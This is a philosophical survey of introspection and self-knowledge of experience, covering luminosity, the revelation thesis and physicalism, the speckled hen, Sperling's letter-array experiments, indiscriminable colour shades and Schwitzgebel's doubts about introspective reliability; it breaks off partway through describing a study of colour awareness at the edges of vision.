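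That seems the right place for the dispute. It would be remarkable if a real person's belief that they feel cold ended in the same millisecond as the feeling. Williamson's argument is therefore fairly strong against the claim that real people can always know whether they feel cold, but weaker against the claim that an ideally reflective person could. *Anti-luminosity* is also mixed in its verdict, rejecting Williamson's argument but offering what it calls a simple refutation of the claim that people always know whether they feel cold. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, adds that mental events and processes might be luminous even if no mental states are.

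Barz accepts the requirement about confidence for the sake of argument and defends luminosity using direct phenomenal concepts. At the last cold moment, the person forms a concept that contains the feeling they have then. A millisecond later that feeling is gone, so they cannot form the same concept or use it in a belief that is false or held with misplaced confidence. They could still think "I am having *that* feeling", meaning the earlier one, but Barz thinks this is too different from the original thought to count against it.

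If he is right, people can always know something about how they feel. But they cannot always know that they feel *cold*, since Barz grants that the ordinary belief Williamson was asking about, "I am having a feeling of cold," is neither safe nor infallible in this case.

### Does the argument apply to awareness?

Williamson's argument concerns knowledge of a truth, and it depends on the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. Someone who attends to how they feel without classifying it does not have to decide where that boundary lies. They are aware of a particular feeling at each moment, whether or not it counts as cold. The safety requirement concerns false beliefs, and awareness without belief cannot be false. Even if such awareness is knowledge, as Giustina thinks, the argument as it stands does not apply to it.

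A critic could try to adapt it. Suppose awareness presents the feeling as having an exact degree of coldness, but is too slow to register changes from one millisecond to the next. Then for much of the morning, awareness would present the feeling as slightly colder than it was, and so would not be perfect. Defenders can reply that if the awareness contains the feeling, it can't lag behind, because it changes whenever the feeling does. Chalmers replies similarly about beliefs in rapidly changing experiences, where a new quality fills the slot at once.

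But a person may not take in everything their awareness contains. The cold morning example therefore does not show that awareness is imperfect, though defenders of perfect awareness still have to explain why someone who is perfectly aware of each tiny change in how they feel would notice none of them.

### How much can a belief carry?

Suppose the patient does have a complete grasp of the ache. While the ache lasts, a direct phenomenal belief could in principle include everything they grasp, if they can attend to the ache's whole character at once and include all of it in a single concept. If they can attend to only one aspect at a time, each belief will include only that aspect. In both cases, the belief can't contain more than the patient has taken in.

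The belief also does not last. Chalmers says that a direct phenomenal concept exists only as long as the experience that gives it its content, apart from perhaps a few moments of vivid memory. The patient may keep a standing concept of what the ache was like, but such concepts are usually less specific, and people have trouble recognising exact qualities later. Words convey even less, because no word in a shared language has the quality of the patient's ache as its meaning. When the patient tells the doctor that the ache is dull, the doctor learns something useful, but only a small part of what the patient grasped, and the patient could be wrong to call the ache dull.

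## Does a complete grasp show what an experience essentially is?

A patient who can't describe an ache well may still feel that they know exactly what it is. They could learn from science what causes the ache and who else has one like it, but it is hard to see what anyone could add about the ache itself. The precise version of this idea is revelation, the thesis that someone who has an experience knows, or is in a position to know, the essence of its phenomenal character. If a complete grasp of an ache included this knowledge, feeling pain might be enough to settle whether pain is a brain process.

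### What revelation claims

In 1992 Mark Johnston introduced the name "Revelation" for the view that seeing a colour shows a person its whole nature. Liu examines the parallel claim about experiences in *Phenomenal Experience and the Thesis of Revelation*. A person could accept one claim without the other, since seeing a tomato might show someone everything about the nature of their experience but very little about the nature of the tomato's redness.

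Stoljar (2006), in *The Argument from Revelation*, explains the claim by comparing an itch with a diamond. People can carry and recognise diamonds without knowing their chemical composition, which is essential to them. If revelation is true, someone with an itch has only inessential facts left to learn about it, such as whether someone else has had a similar itch. The example also shows how revelation differs from self-intimation. Just as people can know that they have a diamond without knowing what diamonds essentially are, someone might always know that they have an ache without knowing what aches essentially are.

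David Lewis gave the most discussed formulation of the thesis in "Should a Materialist Believe in Qualia?" (1995), where he called it the Identification Thesis. He thought people ordinarily assume they know, in "an uncommonly demanding and literal sense", exactly what the qualities of their experiences are. If the thesis is true, someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time learns something that rules out every possibility in which their experience has some other quality.

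Lewis took the essence of a thing to be a property that it necessarily has and that nothing else has. The philosopher Kit Fine had objected to definitions of this kind. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, but belonging to that set is no part of what Socrates is. Goff, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, adds that pain is necessarily such that 100 × 127 = 12,700, but nobody expects to learn this by feeling pain. Goff and Liu therefore follow Fine and take a thing's essence to be what a definition of it would state. For example, a definition of being spherical would state that every point on the surface is the same distance from the centre.

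Liu (2021), in *Revelation and the intuition of dualism*, adds that the definition must capture the essence, not just refer to it. "Being triangular is having a closed shape with three sides" captures what it is to be triangular. "Being triangular is having whatever shape makes something a triangle" is also true, but wouldn't help anyone who didn't already know what triangles were. People may only be able to say "painfulness is *this*", but Liu thinks a defender of revelation can treat "this" as a placeholder for much richer knowledge.

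Defenders usually say that people are *in a position to know* the essence, because it is implausible that every creature with experiences actually knows it. Stoljar accepts that a fox suffers, but finds it incredible that the fox also knows the essence of its suffering, like "some sort of budding Aquinas". Liu suggests that to be in a position to know, a person must be able to attend to the experience and form thoughts about it, and must not be distracted. Stoljar worries that this makes the thesis obscure, since the conditions might also include thinking harder or being cleverer. Goff's version is more definite. He holds that a psychologically normal person can come to know the real nature of a quality by attending to it, whereas a bird cannot attend to its experiences and so does not grasp their nature.

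Revelation can also be full or partial. *Lewis On Revelation* (Stoljar 2005) states the full version, that a person is in a position to know *every* essential property of their experience. *Revelation and Physicalism* (Trogdon) accepts only that concepts of experiences reveal part of the essence. On this view, the quality of seeing red essentially makes anyone whose experience has it feel a certain way, and people who think of the quality by how it feels know that much. Trogdon interprets Martine Nida-Rümelin as holding a partial version too, although she says that to grasp a quality is to understand what having it essentially consists in.

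### The argument that pain is not physical

Physicalists believe that everything, including experience, is fundamentally physical. Philosophers use "the firing of C-fibres" as a stand-in for whatever process in the nervous system a physicalist might identify with pain. If revelation is true, there is a short argument against any such identification:

1. Someone who attends to a pain is in a position to know the whole essence of painfulness.
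2. If painfulness is the firing of C-fibres, then being the firing of C-fibres is part of its essence.
3. Attending to a pain does not put anyone in a position to know that painfulness is the firing of C-fibres.
4. So painfulness is not the firing of C-fibres.

Lewis, a physicalist, accepted that revelation and physicalism are incompatible, so he rejected revelation. He remarked, "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!"

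Premise 3 seems undeniable for C-fibres, but some physicalists define pain in everyday terms by its causes and effects. They might say that pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that makes people want it to stop. Perhaps someone in pain *can* know that just by attending to it. Liu replies that a headache reveals nothing about bodily damage. If the physicalist removes damage from the definition and keeps only what a person could learn from the feeling alone, such as that it makes them wince and want it to stop, the definition also fits the experience of biting into a lemon or hearing a loud fire alarm. This is a convincing defence of premise 3, because it shows that any definition specific enough to single out pain includes things that pain does not reveal.

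Premise 1 is more vulnerable because it requires full revelation. Trogdon sees no reason to believe that experience reveals more than part of the essence, and if it reveals only part, being physical could belong to the rest. Antoine Arnauld made a similar objection to René Descartes, who had argued that he was essentially a thinking thing and not a body. Arnauld observed that someone can clearly understand that a triangle is right-angled and still wrongly think that Pythagoras's theorem does not apply to it. Similarly, a patient might know that painfulness essentially involves hurting without knowing that it also essentially involves nerve cells. Miranda-Quiroga (2025) also argues that revelation does not give access to all the essential facts about the qualities of experience, including facts about what grounds them and what they dispose people to do.

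Trogdon thinks the argument fails even if revelation is full. Someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same person. A concept of pain might similarly include every essential property of pain, but present the physical ones without showing that they are physical. Liu's distinction between capturing an essence and referring to it suggests a reply, since "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are names, and neither tells anyone what the man essentially is. Liu doubts that one quality could have two independent definitions that both capture its essence, especially if painfulness seems simple under one and is a complex event in the nervous system under the other. She seems right, but her reply makes revelation a stronger claim, and revelation therefore needs more support.

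Goff gives two reasons to believe that direct awareness reveals what an experience essentially is. One is that the nature of our pain *seems* to be directly revealed to us. The other is that people have a kind of certainty about their experiences. Someone in agony after losing a leg can be certain that they feel like *that*, but cannot be equally certain that there is a laptop in front of them, because they might be in a computer simulation. Goff thinks we can explain this certainty if people are acquainted with the real nature of their agony. But the certainty is about whether the agony exists, not about what it essentially is. If a belief can contain the feeling it is about, as Chalmers thinks, that might explain the certainty equally well.

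Lewis thought revelation was part of people's ordinary understanding of experience, because so many philosophers find it obvious. Stoljar suspects these philosophers are confusing it with a weaker claim. He divides revelation into two claims: that anyone who has an experience understands what it is, and that understanding what an experience is means knowing its essence. The first is plausible, but the second needs an argument, because people understand what diamonds are, in the ordinary sense, without knowing their essence. Liu agrees with Lewis, arguing from how people judge certain everyday remarks about experience. Even if she is right about how people think, revelation may be false, as Lewis himself believed.

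Accepting the argument against physicalism also creates problems. Stoljar points out that similar reasoning would refute someone who identified pains with thoughts in the mind of God, or with arrangements of pumpkins. Experiences would have to be basic and wholly distinct from everything else. Goff (2020), in *Revelation, consciousness+ and the phenomenal powers view*, discusses another difficulty. Introspection does not seem to reveal that experiences essentially cause anything, so revelation gives some reason to think that they have no effects. It would be strange if a patient's pain were not what made them call the doctor, but Goff thinks he can avoid this result.

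### Grasping a feeling without knowing its nature

This would matter little to the patient's grasp of the ache if a complete grasp did not require revelation. A tempting argument for that requirement is that painfulness is just the way pain feels, so someone who has grasped everything about how pain feels has grasped everything about painfulness, including its essence.

The phrase "everything about" is ambiguous. It could mean every aspect of the feeling, such as its dullness and its pulsing, or every fact about the feeling. If painfulness is the firing of C-fibres, that is a fact about the feeling but need not be a further aspect of how it feels. Russell similarly distinguished knowing a colour from knowing truths about it. Revelation concerns knowledge of truths. Stoljar and Liu both emphasise that it requires a person to know *that* painfulness is so-and-so, where "so-and-so" captures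 its essence.

Someone can know, of a quality that is in fact physical, that it is the quality they are feeling, without knowing what that quality essentially is. In a passage Stoljar quotes, Lewis compared this to knowing of Fred that he is a burglar without being able to identify Fred. Lewis could therefore deny revelation and still allow that people are acquainted with the qualities of their experiences.

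This leaves room for the view that a person can grasp all of an experience's phenomenal character while its underlying nature stays hidden. Goff attributes a similar view to the physicalists David Papineau and Katalin Balog. Balog says that concepts which contain an experience give people "direct, unmediated, substantial insight" into the nature of their experiences, but that this insight reveals nothing about the experiences' metaphysical nature. Goff concludes that "substantial" insight, in Balog's sense, does not include knowing what the experience really is.

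Goff illustrates what he thinks is missing with a guessing game. Before his friend David reveals that his favourite property is sphericity, Goff can refer to it as "David's favourite property" without knowing what it is. This comparison is unfair to the patient, who has felt the ache and is not just referring to it. A closer comparison would be a child who has held a ball and looked at it from every side. No part of the ball's shape is hidden from the child, but the child may still not know that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre.

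Goff could answer that the child might work this out by thinking about the shape, whereas nobody could work out that pain is the firing of C-fibres by thinking about how it feels. This difference may be a reason to doubt that pain *is* the firing of C-fibres, but it does not show that a patient who knows nothing about C-fibres has missed any part of how the ache feels. A complete grasp of phenomenal character would entail revelation only if everything essential to an experience were part of how it feels, and physicalists deny this.

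### Williford on incomplete self-knowledge

In *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance* (2015), Kenneth Williford holds that every episode of consciousness is acquainted with itself but has only incomplete knowledge of itself. One reason he gives for this incompleteness is the grain problem. An expanse of red in visual experience can seem perfectly uniform, but the accompanying brain activity involves vast numbers of separate cells and electrical changes. If the experience and the brain activity are identical, it is puzzling why this structure does not appear in the experience.

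Lewis noticed that revelation would rule out a hidden structure, or "grain", in the quality of an experience. If people knew the whole essence of a quality, and its structure were part of that essence, they would be in a position to know about the structure. They notice no structure in the quality of seeing red, so if revelation were true, that quality would have none.

Williford answers that an experience that does not seem complex need not seem simple. He draws a comparison with the headless woman, a stage illusion in which the audience cannot see a woman's head and so thinks she seems to have none. He suggests that colours might seem simple because people cannot make out any finer detail by introspecting, much as a distant crowd can look like a single patch. Inferring that the qualities really are simple would require assuming that introspection misses nothing.

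Williford is right that failing to notice structure is different from noticing that there is none. But he takes revelation to be the claim that acquaintance reveals *all* the properties of an experience's qualities, which is much more than a complete grasp of phenomenal character requires. Someone could know nothing about the cells involved in seeing red and still take in everything about how red looks to them. Hidden structure would make their grasp incomplete only if it were part of what the experience is like.

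### Could an experience have parts that nobody can notice?

Lee (2019), in *The Microstructure of Experience*, argues that experience might have hidden structure of this kind. Tables have properties too small to see, and these make up the properties people do see. Similarly, the qualities people notice when they introspect might be made up of much finer ones that they cannot notice.

Many philosophers find this absurd, because they think there is no difference between how an experience appears and how it is. Lee replies that "appears" is ambiguous. The finer qualities do appear in the sense that they contribute to how the experience feels, but not in the sense that people are inclined to judge that they are present. Lee compares the experience to an image made from many transparent photographic layers. Viewers cannot pick out the individual layers, but removing one would change what they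 see.

Lee argues that a person can introspect an experience without being in a position to know which smaller experiences make it up. Lee's counterexample draws on pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows damage to a part of the brain called the insula. People with this condition report feeling pain when they put a hand in ice water or on a hot stove, but they do not find it unpleasant and feel no urge to stop it. On the standard explanation, pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and these people have lost only the unpleasant part. Yet most people who introspect their pains are inclined to think of pain as a simple quality.

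The case is good evidence that people can be wrong about the structure of an experience, but weaker evidence that they miss any part of it. People in ordinary pain are certainly aware of the unpleasantness. They don't realise that it could occur without the rest, but that is a fact about pain, not a missing part of the feeling. The case also involves only two parts, while the grain problem might require an enormous number of tiny ones. Lee thinks that whether these exist is largely an empirical question, which nobody yet has the tools to answer.

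In *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, Roelofs (2020) has a particular reason to reconcile hidden parts with revelation. Roelofs defends a form of panpsychism on which the fundamental physical things have experiences, and these experiences make up human ones. Such panpsychists often use revelation to argue against physicalism. Critics object that if introspection revealed the nature of experience, it would reveal these tiny experiences too.

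Roelofs answers that knowing the nature of a thing does not require knowing what makes it up. Someone who knew the nature of squares but not of triangles could not work out that every square divides into four right-angled triangles. Similarly, people could know the whole nature of a taste and still be unable to tell which tiny experiences compose it, because they have no separate knowledge of those experiences. Roelofs argues that physicalists cannot easily use this defence because they usually think we already understand the nature of physical properties. If so, we should be able to see how those properties make up a pain.

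Roelofs also explains why an experience with many parts would seem smooth. Two experiences are "confused", in Roelofs's sense, if a person cannot attend to one without attending to the other. An untrained coffee drinker might have the same taste and aroma experiences as a connoisseur but notice only one blended flavour and be unable to pick out the bitterness. Training can remove this kind of confusion. If some confusion remained however much people practised, they could not discover it by introspecting, and would naturally mistake the blend for something without parts.

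The untrained drinker's grasp of the flavour may be complete. Someone who knows that two numbers add up to twelve knows the total exactly, even without knowing whether the numbers are five and seven or four and eight. If the phenomenal character of the drinker's experience is like the total, the drinker can grasp all of it without being able to separate the bitterness from the aroma. Roelofs's view of the tiny experiences fits this reading, since it allows two experiences made of different tiny ones to have the same phenomenal character. Lee's finer qualities are harder to fit with this reading, because Lee counts each of them as part of what the experience is like. If such qualities exist, a defender of complete grasp has to say that people take them in together as a blend, even though they could never notice one of them on its own.

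## Can a grasp be complete if it misses fine detail?

Nobody can yet test whether experience has parts too small to notice, but people also seem to miss detail in plain view. Suppose someone glances, in good light, at a hen with 48 speckles visible on the side facing them. They can see that there are a lot of speckles, but not that there are 48. If looking 48-speckled is part of what the experience is like, they seem to have missed something about their own experience.

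A. J. Ayer thought that anyone who sees a speckled hen is directly aware of a speckled sense-datum. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked him how many speckles the sense-datum had. As Butterworth explains in *Numerosity Perception* (2008), Ayer answered in 1940 that it had no definite number unless the person counted them. Roderick Chisholm took up the problem in 1942. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Certainty* (2024) reproduces, he wrote that the serious difficulty was that we are "unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice", not that some speckles go unnoticed.

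In 2003 Ernest Sosa used the speckled hen example to argue against acquaintance theorists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who guesses that their visual field contains 48 speckles may be right, and may be directly aware of the experience that makes the guess true. But they are still only guessing, so direct awareness is not enough to justify a belief.

Sosa's objection concerns beliefs. A defender of complete grasp has to say whether the experience has a definite number of speckles and, if it does, whether the person takes them all in.

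### An experience with no definite number

If Ayer was right, the person has missed nothing, because the image had no definite number of speckles to miss. Butterworth finds this unsatisfactory and compares it to saying that there will be a test next week, but on no particular day. Chisholm had argued similarly, according to Fantl and Howell's *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens* (2003). Someone who accepts Ayer's answer contradicts themselves by admitting that the image has, say, more than five speckles and fewer than a thousand, but denying that it has six, seven, or any other number in between.

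Chisholm's argument seems to work against Ayer's sense-datum, which was supposed to be speckled itself and so must have a definite number of speckles. But an experience that represents the hen as having many speckles may not represent any particular number, just as a teacher can announce a test without saying which day it will happen, though it must happen on some day. Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, argues that the puzzle depends on treating experience too much like a picture, in which general features always come from more specific ones. Vision often picks up general information without the specifics.

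An experiment by the psychologists David Burr and John Ross, which Butterworth describes, gives this some support. After people looked at a patch of many dots for 30 seconds, the next patch they saw seemed to have fewer dots than it otherwise would. After looking at 400 dots, they needed three times as many dots as usual in a patch for it to look equally numerous. In a demonstration of the effect, two identical patches seem to have different numbers of dots, although no particular dot seems to have disappeared. Burr and Ross suggest that the visual system extracts a statistical description of the scene instead of recording each dot.

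The experiment shows that how numerous dots look depends on more than which dots a person sees. Someone could therefore fully grasp how numerous the speckles look without knowing that there are 48. The experience could still have a definite number of speckles, because people might experience each speckle and also have a separate, rougher impression of how many there are.

Fantl and Howell object that the image seems to have a definite number of speckles. If it has no definite number, people are wrong about their own experience, so treating the experience as indefinite does not avoid error. One could reply that the hen, rather than the image, seems to have a definite number of speckles, and the hen does have one. People would be mistaken only if they concluded that their experience has one too. Even then, someone can have a false belief about an experience and still grasp it very well, as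 the dental patient who mistakes pressure for pain shows.

### Seeing every speckle without counting

Fred Dretske thought that someone could see each speckle on a hen and still not know how many there are. In his example, a person looks carefully enough at a hen to see all 27 of its speckles but does not count them. The person is aware of 27 things, but not of the *fact* that there are 27. Michael Tye disagrees, and holds that the person sees all the speckles but does not see each one.

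Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, thinks Tye and Dretske are each right about some cases. He imagines a flock of geese at four distances. From very far away, the flock looks like a dark cloud, and nobody sees any geese in it. When it is nearer, people see a mass of dots but cannot keep their eyes on any one of them, as with the "snow" on an untuned television, which fits Tye's description. When it is nearer still, people can pick out any goose and follow it, but they do not see how many there are, as Dretske said. If there are only five geese close by, people can see that there are five.

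If Dretske's description fits the hen, the person's grasp may be complete. Someone who has tipped all their coins onto a table can see all of them before knowing how much money there is. Counting them adds a new fact about coins they could already see. Fantl and Howell argue that counting the speckles would be pointless unless the person's knowledge of the image fell short in some way. That seems right about knowledge of truths, but awareness of the speckles could be complete without knowledge of their number.

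In his reply to Sosa, Richard Feldman suggests that people have concepts of simple visual qualities, perhaps including small numbers of things, but that most people have no concept of how 48 speckles look. They can think of 48 as the number after 47, but they can't match that thought directly to what they see. If so, a person could take in everything about how the hen looks and still be unable to form a justified belief about the number of speckles.

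Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia associates with Fumerton and BonJour, is that people can be directly aware of an experience without being aware of every aspect of it. Someone might be aware that the hen looks many-speckled but not that it looks 48-speckled, just as they might notice that a car is dark without noticing its exact shade. This answers Sosa, since the person is not aware of what would make their guess true. But if looking 48-speckled is part of what the experience is like, their grasp of it is incomplete.

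Gertler accepts that seeing 48 speckles can feel different from seeing 47 without the person being able to tell, and her modest thesis about some introspective judgements allows for this. She recommends being so cautious that one is not inclined to believe anything about one's experience that the experience itself does not settle. A person this cautious who looked at the hen would not be inclined to believe they were experiencing 48 speckles. They would make fewer mistakes, but only because they would believe less, and their caution would not help them take in any detail they had missed.

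Whether Dretske's description or Fumerton's is closer to the truth depends on how much people take in at a glance. Asking people how many speckles they saw does not settle this, because they might see the speckles and lose track of them before they can answer.

### How many letters do people see?

Many philosophers hold that visual experience is rich, as Tye notes in *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), the psychologist George Sperling tried to measure how much people take in from a brief glance. He flashed arrays of letters for a twentieth of a second and asked people to write down as many as they could. They averaged between four and five, even when there were twelve, but insisted that they had seen more letters than they could remember afterwards.

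Sperling then asked people to report only part of the array. In one version, there were three rows of four letters, and a high, middle or low tone just after the letters vanished signalled which row to report. Because people did not know the row in advance, their score on it was a fair sample of what they could have reported from any row. They got about 76% of the letters right. This suggests that about nine of the twelve letters (0.76 × 12 ≈ 9.1) were available when the tone sounded, roughly twice as many as people could report when asked for the whole array. The advantage shrank when the tone came later, and had almost gone after a second.

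The philosopher Ned Block thinks that people in this experiment consciously see all or almost all of the letters, each with a specific shape, but can hold only about four in working memory. He says experience "overflows" what people can report. This would explain why people say they saw all the letters and how they can report whichever row the tone indicates.

Block also relies on a 2003 experiment by Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme. They showed people eight rectangles, some upright and some on their sides, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, and asked whether a particular rectangle had turned. When people learned which one only as the rectangles came back, they could keep track of about four. When a marker pointed to its location during the blank interval, they could keep track of nearly all eight, even if the marker appeared a second or more after the rectangles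 had vanished.

Some critics reply that the details may be stored unconsciously until attention selects them. Sid Kouider and his colleagues suggest that people see a few letters clearly and the rest only as vague letter-like shapes, which they take to be ordinary letters because that is what they expect. In a 2009 experiment, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider put rotated and mirror-reversed letters in rows that people did not have to report, and people often believed they had seen only normal letters. This result weakens Block's appeal to what people say they saw, although people may have seen the odd shapes and classified them wrongly.

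The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that the tone might affect what people experience in the first place. People's experience of a brief event sometimes depends on what happens just after it, so someone who hears the high tone may see the top row clearly and the others only vaguely. Claire Sergent and her colleagues made this idea more plausible in 2013, when they found that people were more likely to report seeing a faint striped patch if their attention was drawn to its location up to 400 milliseconds after it disappeared. If Phillips is right, nobody ever has a clear experience of all three rows. His explanation fits Landman's experiment less naturally, because the marker in that experiment could come much later.

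More recent experiments have tested what people see in the rows they are not attending to. In 2014 Zohar Bronfman and his colleagues asked people to remember letters from one row of a coloured array. People could also judge how varied the colours in the other rows were without getting worse at remembering the letters. The researchers concluded that people had experienced those colours. But in 2016 Emily Ward, Adam Bear and Brian Scholl found that people could judge the variety of the colours even when they failed to notice that every colour had changed partway through the trial. This fits Burr and Ross's suggestion about the dots, since people might see that the colours are varied without seeing which colours are there.

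It is therefore still unclear whether people consciously see the individual letters they cannot report. But even if Block is right that they do, calling their grasp complete would go beyond the evidence. Sperling estimated that nine of the twelve letters were available to them. Some of the others may have faded before people could report them, but his results don't show that people took in all twelve.

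Being able to report *any* row is also different from being able to report *every* row. In Sperling's experiment, people could have used the information about whichever row they heard the tone for, but not about all three. If a complete grasp only requires taking in information, they may have come close to one. If it also requires being able to use the information, which Giustina thinks takes attention, they could have grasped any one row but never grasped the whole array. This second standard fits better with the reason for saying that the worker with a stomach ache can learn something by attending to it.

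### Shades that people cannot tell apart

People could miss detail even in an experience with nothing to count. In 1968 David Armstrong imagined three pieces of cloth, A, B and C, that differ only slightly in colour. Someone looking at them cannot tell A from B, or B from C, but can tell A from C. Suppose that two experiences are exactly alike in colour whenever the person cannot tell them apart. Then:

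1. The person's experience of A is exactly like their experience of B.
2. Their experience of B is exactly like their experience of C.
3. So their experience of A is exactly like their experience of C.
4. But they can tell A from C, so these two experiences are not exactly alike.

Hilary Putnam later used a hundred cards that ran from white to deep pink, each very slightly pinker than the one before. Armstrong and Putnam both concluded that there are no inner items or states with the qualities philosophers had attributed to them. But one can avoid the contradiction by denying that experiences must be alike whenever people cannot tell them apart. In that case, the experiences of A and B, or of B and C, differ in a way the person doesn't notice, even when attending carefully to both.

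A person who cannot tell A from B by comparing them directly may still be able to discover indirectly that their experiences of A and B differ. Stazicker (2018), in *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties*, describes a test for this that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If the person can tell A from C but not B from C, their experiences of A and B are probably different.

Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton replied to Armstrong in 1973, pointing out that he had assumed B looks the same whichever cloth it is compared with. Perhaps B looks exactly like A when next to A, and exactly like C when next to C. The first two steps would then concern different experiences of B, and the third would not follow. Fantl and Howell reply that showing all three cloths at once may not rule this out, because people would probably still compare them in pairs. If someone could take in all three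 together, B would have to look two different ways at the same time, which makes little sense.

Stazicker objects that if B's look shifts between two exact shades while the cloth stays the same, people must often be seeing its colour wrongly, even in good light. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of perception, but it is less of a problem for the claim that people can perfectly grasp their own *experience*. If B really does look slightly redder next to C, someone who takes in this redder look is right about their experience, even if they are wrong about the cloth. A defender of Jackson and Pinkerton still has to explain why people don't notice the shift. Fantl and Howell suggest that people would have to be systematically bad at remembering how B looked a moment earlier.

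Stazicker's own solution is that experience is not exact. He usually discusses lengths, which make the idea easy to illustrate. Suppose three lines look to someone as if their lengths are somewhere in these ranges:

| Line | How long it looks |
|---|---|
| A | 9.9 to 10.1 cm |
| B | 10.0 to 10.2 cm |
| C | 10.15 to 10.35 cm |

The ranges for A and B overlap, and so do the ranges for B and C, so as far as the person can see, the lines in each pair might be the same length. But the ranges for A and C do not overlap, so they look different. Stazicker proposes that people judge two lines to differ when their ranges do not overlap. This explanation does not require any line to change how it looks or anyone to see a length wrongly.

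This solution does not give people a complete grasp of how each line looks. A and B look slightly different because they have different ranges, and the person cannot tell. Stazicker accepts this and concludes that introspection is inexact too. Indefinite experience would explain why someone looking at the hen has missed nothing, but someone comparing the lines still misses a difference in how they look.

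The philosopher Delia Graff Fara rejected the example. In *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001, published as Delia Graff), she argued that there is no series in which every neighbouring pair looks the same but the first and last look different. If two cards look the same and one looks red, the other must look red too. So if every neighbouring pair looked the same and the first card looked red, all the cards would look red. If the ends look different, then, two neighbours somewhere must look different too. She argued that people think otherwise partly because they misunderstand the limits of their ability to detect small changes. Failing to detect a difference between two cards does not show that they look the same.

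Her argument removes the contradiction, but whether it helps a defender of complete grasp depends on whether people can spot the difference between the two cards that look different. If they can, they have missed nothing. It would be surprising if they always could, because the steps between the cards can be arbitrarily small. Perhaps the cards' appearance changes in noticeable jumps, at slightly different places each time, so that people never find one particular pair they can always tell apart. But if the pair looks different and the person does not notice, introspection has again failed to reveal a difference in their experience.

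A defender could still say that the person grasps each shade completely and only fails to compare them, a kind of mistake that Chalmers allows for. Comparing can go wrong when there is a lot to compare. Someone may see every letter on two printed pages and not notice that one is different, but they can find it by checking letter by letter. Two plain shades have no such parts to check. If someone attends to both, takes in exactly how each looks, and still cannot see any difference, it is hard to say what went wrong with the comparison. It is more natural to think that they took in each shade only approximately.

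## Do mistakes about our own experiences count against a perfect grasp?

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that even when people attend calmly and carefully to their current experiences, they make large mistakes about them, not just small ones such as missing a tiny difference between two shades. Most philosophers who reject infallibility admit only minor mistakes, such as brief ones or ones about fine detail, but Schwitzgebel thinks people often get even the most basic features wrong. If he is right, a defender of perfect grasp has to explain how someone could grasp an experience perfectly and still be badly wrong about it.

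### Emotion, vision and thought

Schwitzgebel asks readers to attend to whatever emotion they are feeling and say whether it has a location and whether it includes anything besides bodily sensations. He expects them to hesitate, though people can answer similar questions about the shape and colour of a desk at once. He thinks this is because the emotion itself is unclear, not merely because they lack the words. Someone who can't name the shade of orange of their car, by contrast, might still know exactly what shade it is.

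He also describes outright mistakes. When his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again, he checks sincerely, finds no anger and denies it. He says he is usually wrong in these situations, because his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

His example from vision is that most people tell him a wide area of their desk looks clear at once. But eyesight is sharp only in a central area about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a test in which you stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen.

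Background knowledge might sharpen our experience of the outer visual field, so poor eyesight there does not prove that the experience is unclear. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people to think about how the outer areas look without turning their eyes towards them. Most then decide that only a small, shifting area is clear, and that they were wrong to say everything was clear at once. He suspects they had reached that first answer by looking straight at the stapler, then the pen, then the wood grain. Even if the first answer was right and the second wrong, they still made a large mistake while introspecting carefully.

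His third example is thinking. In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar spent a week discussing, among other things, whether thinking has a phenomenal character of its own, beyond the images, inner speech and feelings that accompany it. At the end of the week, seventeen said it does and eight disagreed.

Giustina and Kriegel find two arguments in these examples. One is about people's inability to describe their experiences:

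1. If introspection were a reliable way to form beliefs, people could make detailed and correct judgements about their current experience.
2. They usually cannot.
3. So introspection is unreliable.

The other is about disagreement:

1. Philosophers who introspect carefully disagree about whether thinking has its own phenomenal character.
2. If introspection were reliable, they would agree about something so basic.
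3. So introspection is unreliable.

The argument from disagreement assumes that the philosophers have similar experiences, but perhaps thinking has its own character for some people and not for others. Schwitzgebel replies that human bodies and behaviour vary only within limits, and that it would be odd if people so alike in other ways had such different experiences. Perhaps instead people's experiences differ only while they introspect. Everyone might then be right at the time, but people who later decide that their earlier answer was a mistake would usually be wrong to do so, because their experience would have changed without their noticing.

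Schwitzgebel asks whether an emotion consists entirely of bodily feelings. This is partly a theoretical question about how to divide up an experience, and someone could take in the whole feeling without knowing the answer. He also asks whether one feels angry at all, and how much of a desk looks clear. These questions are plainer, so mistakes about them are a bigger problem for a defender of perfect grasp.

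### Removing colour from the edges of a scene

Most people also think they see colour all the way to the edges of their vision. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested this with 160 people in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their gaze. The headsets surrounded them with films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street where people were dancing. Their only task was to look around as they normally would.

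Each person explored five scenes for 20 seconds apiece. The first four stayed in full colour. Seven seconds into the fifth, the colour began to fade from everything except a circle around where the person was looking. The fade took five seconds, and the area outside the circle stayed black and white for the last eight. The circle moved with the person's eyes, so they saw colour wherever they looked.

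Immediately afterwards, the experimenter asked four questions, starting with whether the person had noticed anything strange and ending with whether they had noticed anything different about the colours. The experimenter then showed them the scene again and pointed out the change. The researchers counted people as unaware only if they answered no to every question and then confirmed that they had not noticed the change. The four groups had 40 people each, and the circle was a different size for each group.

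| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice the change |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

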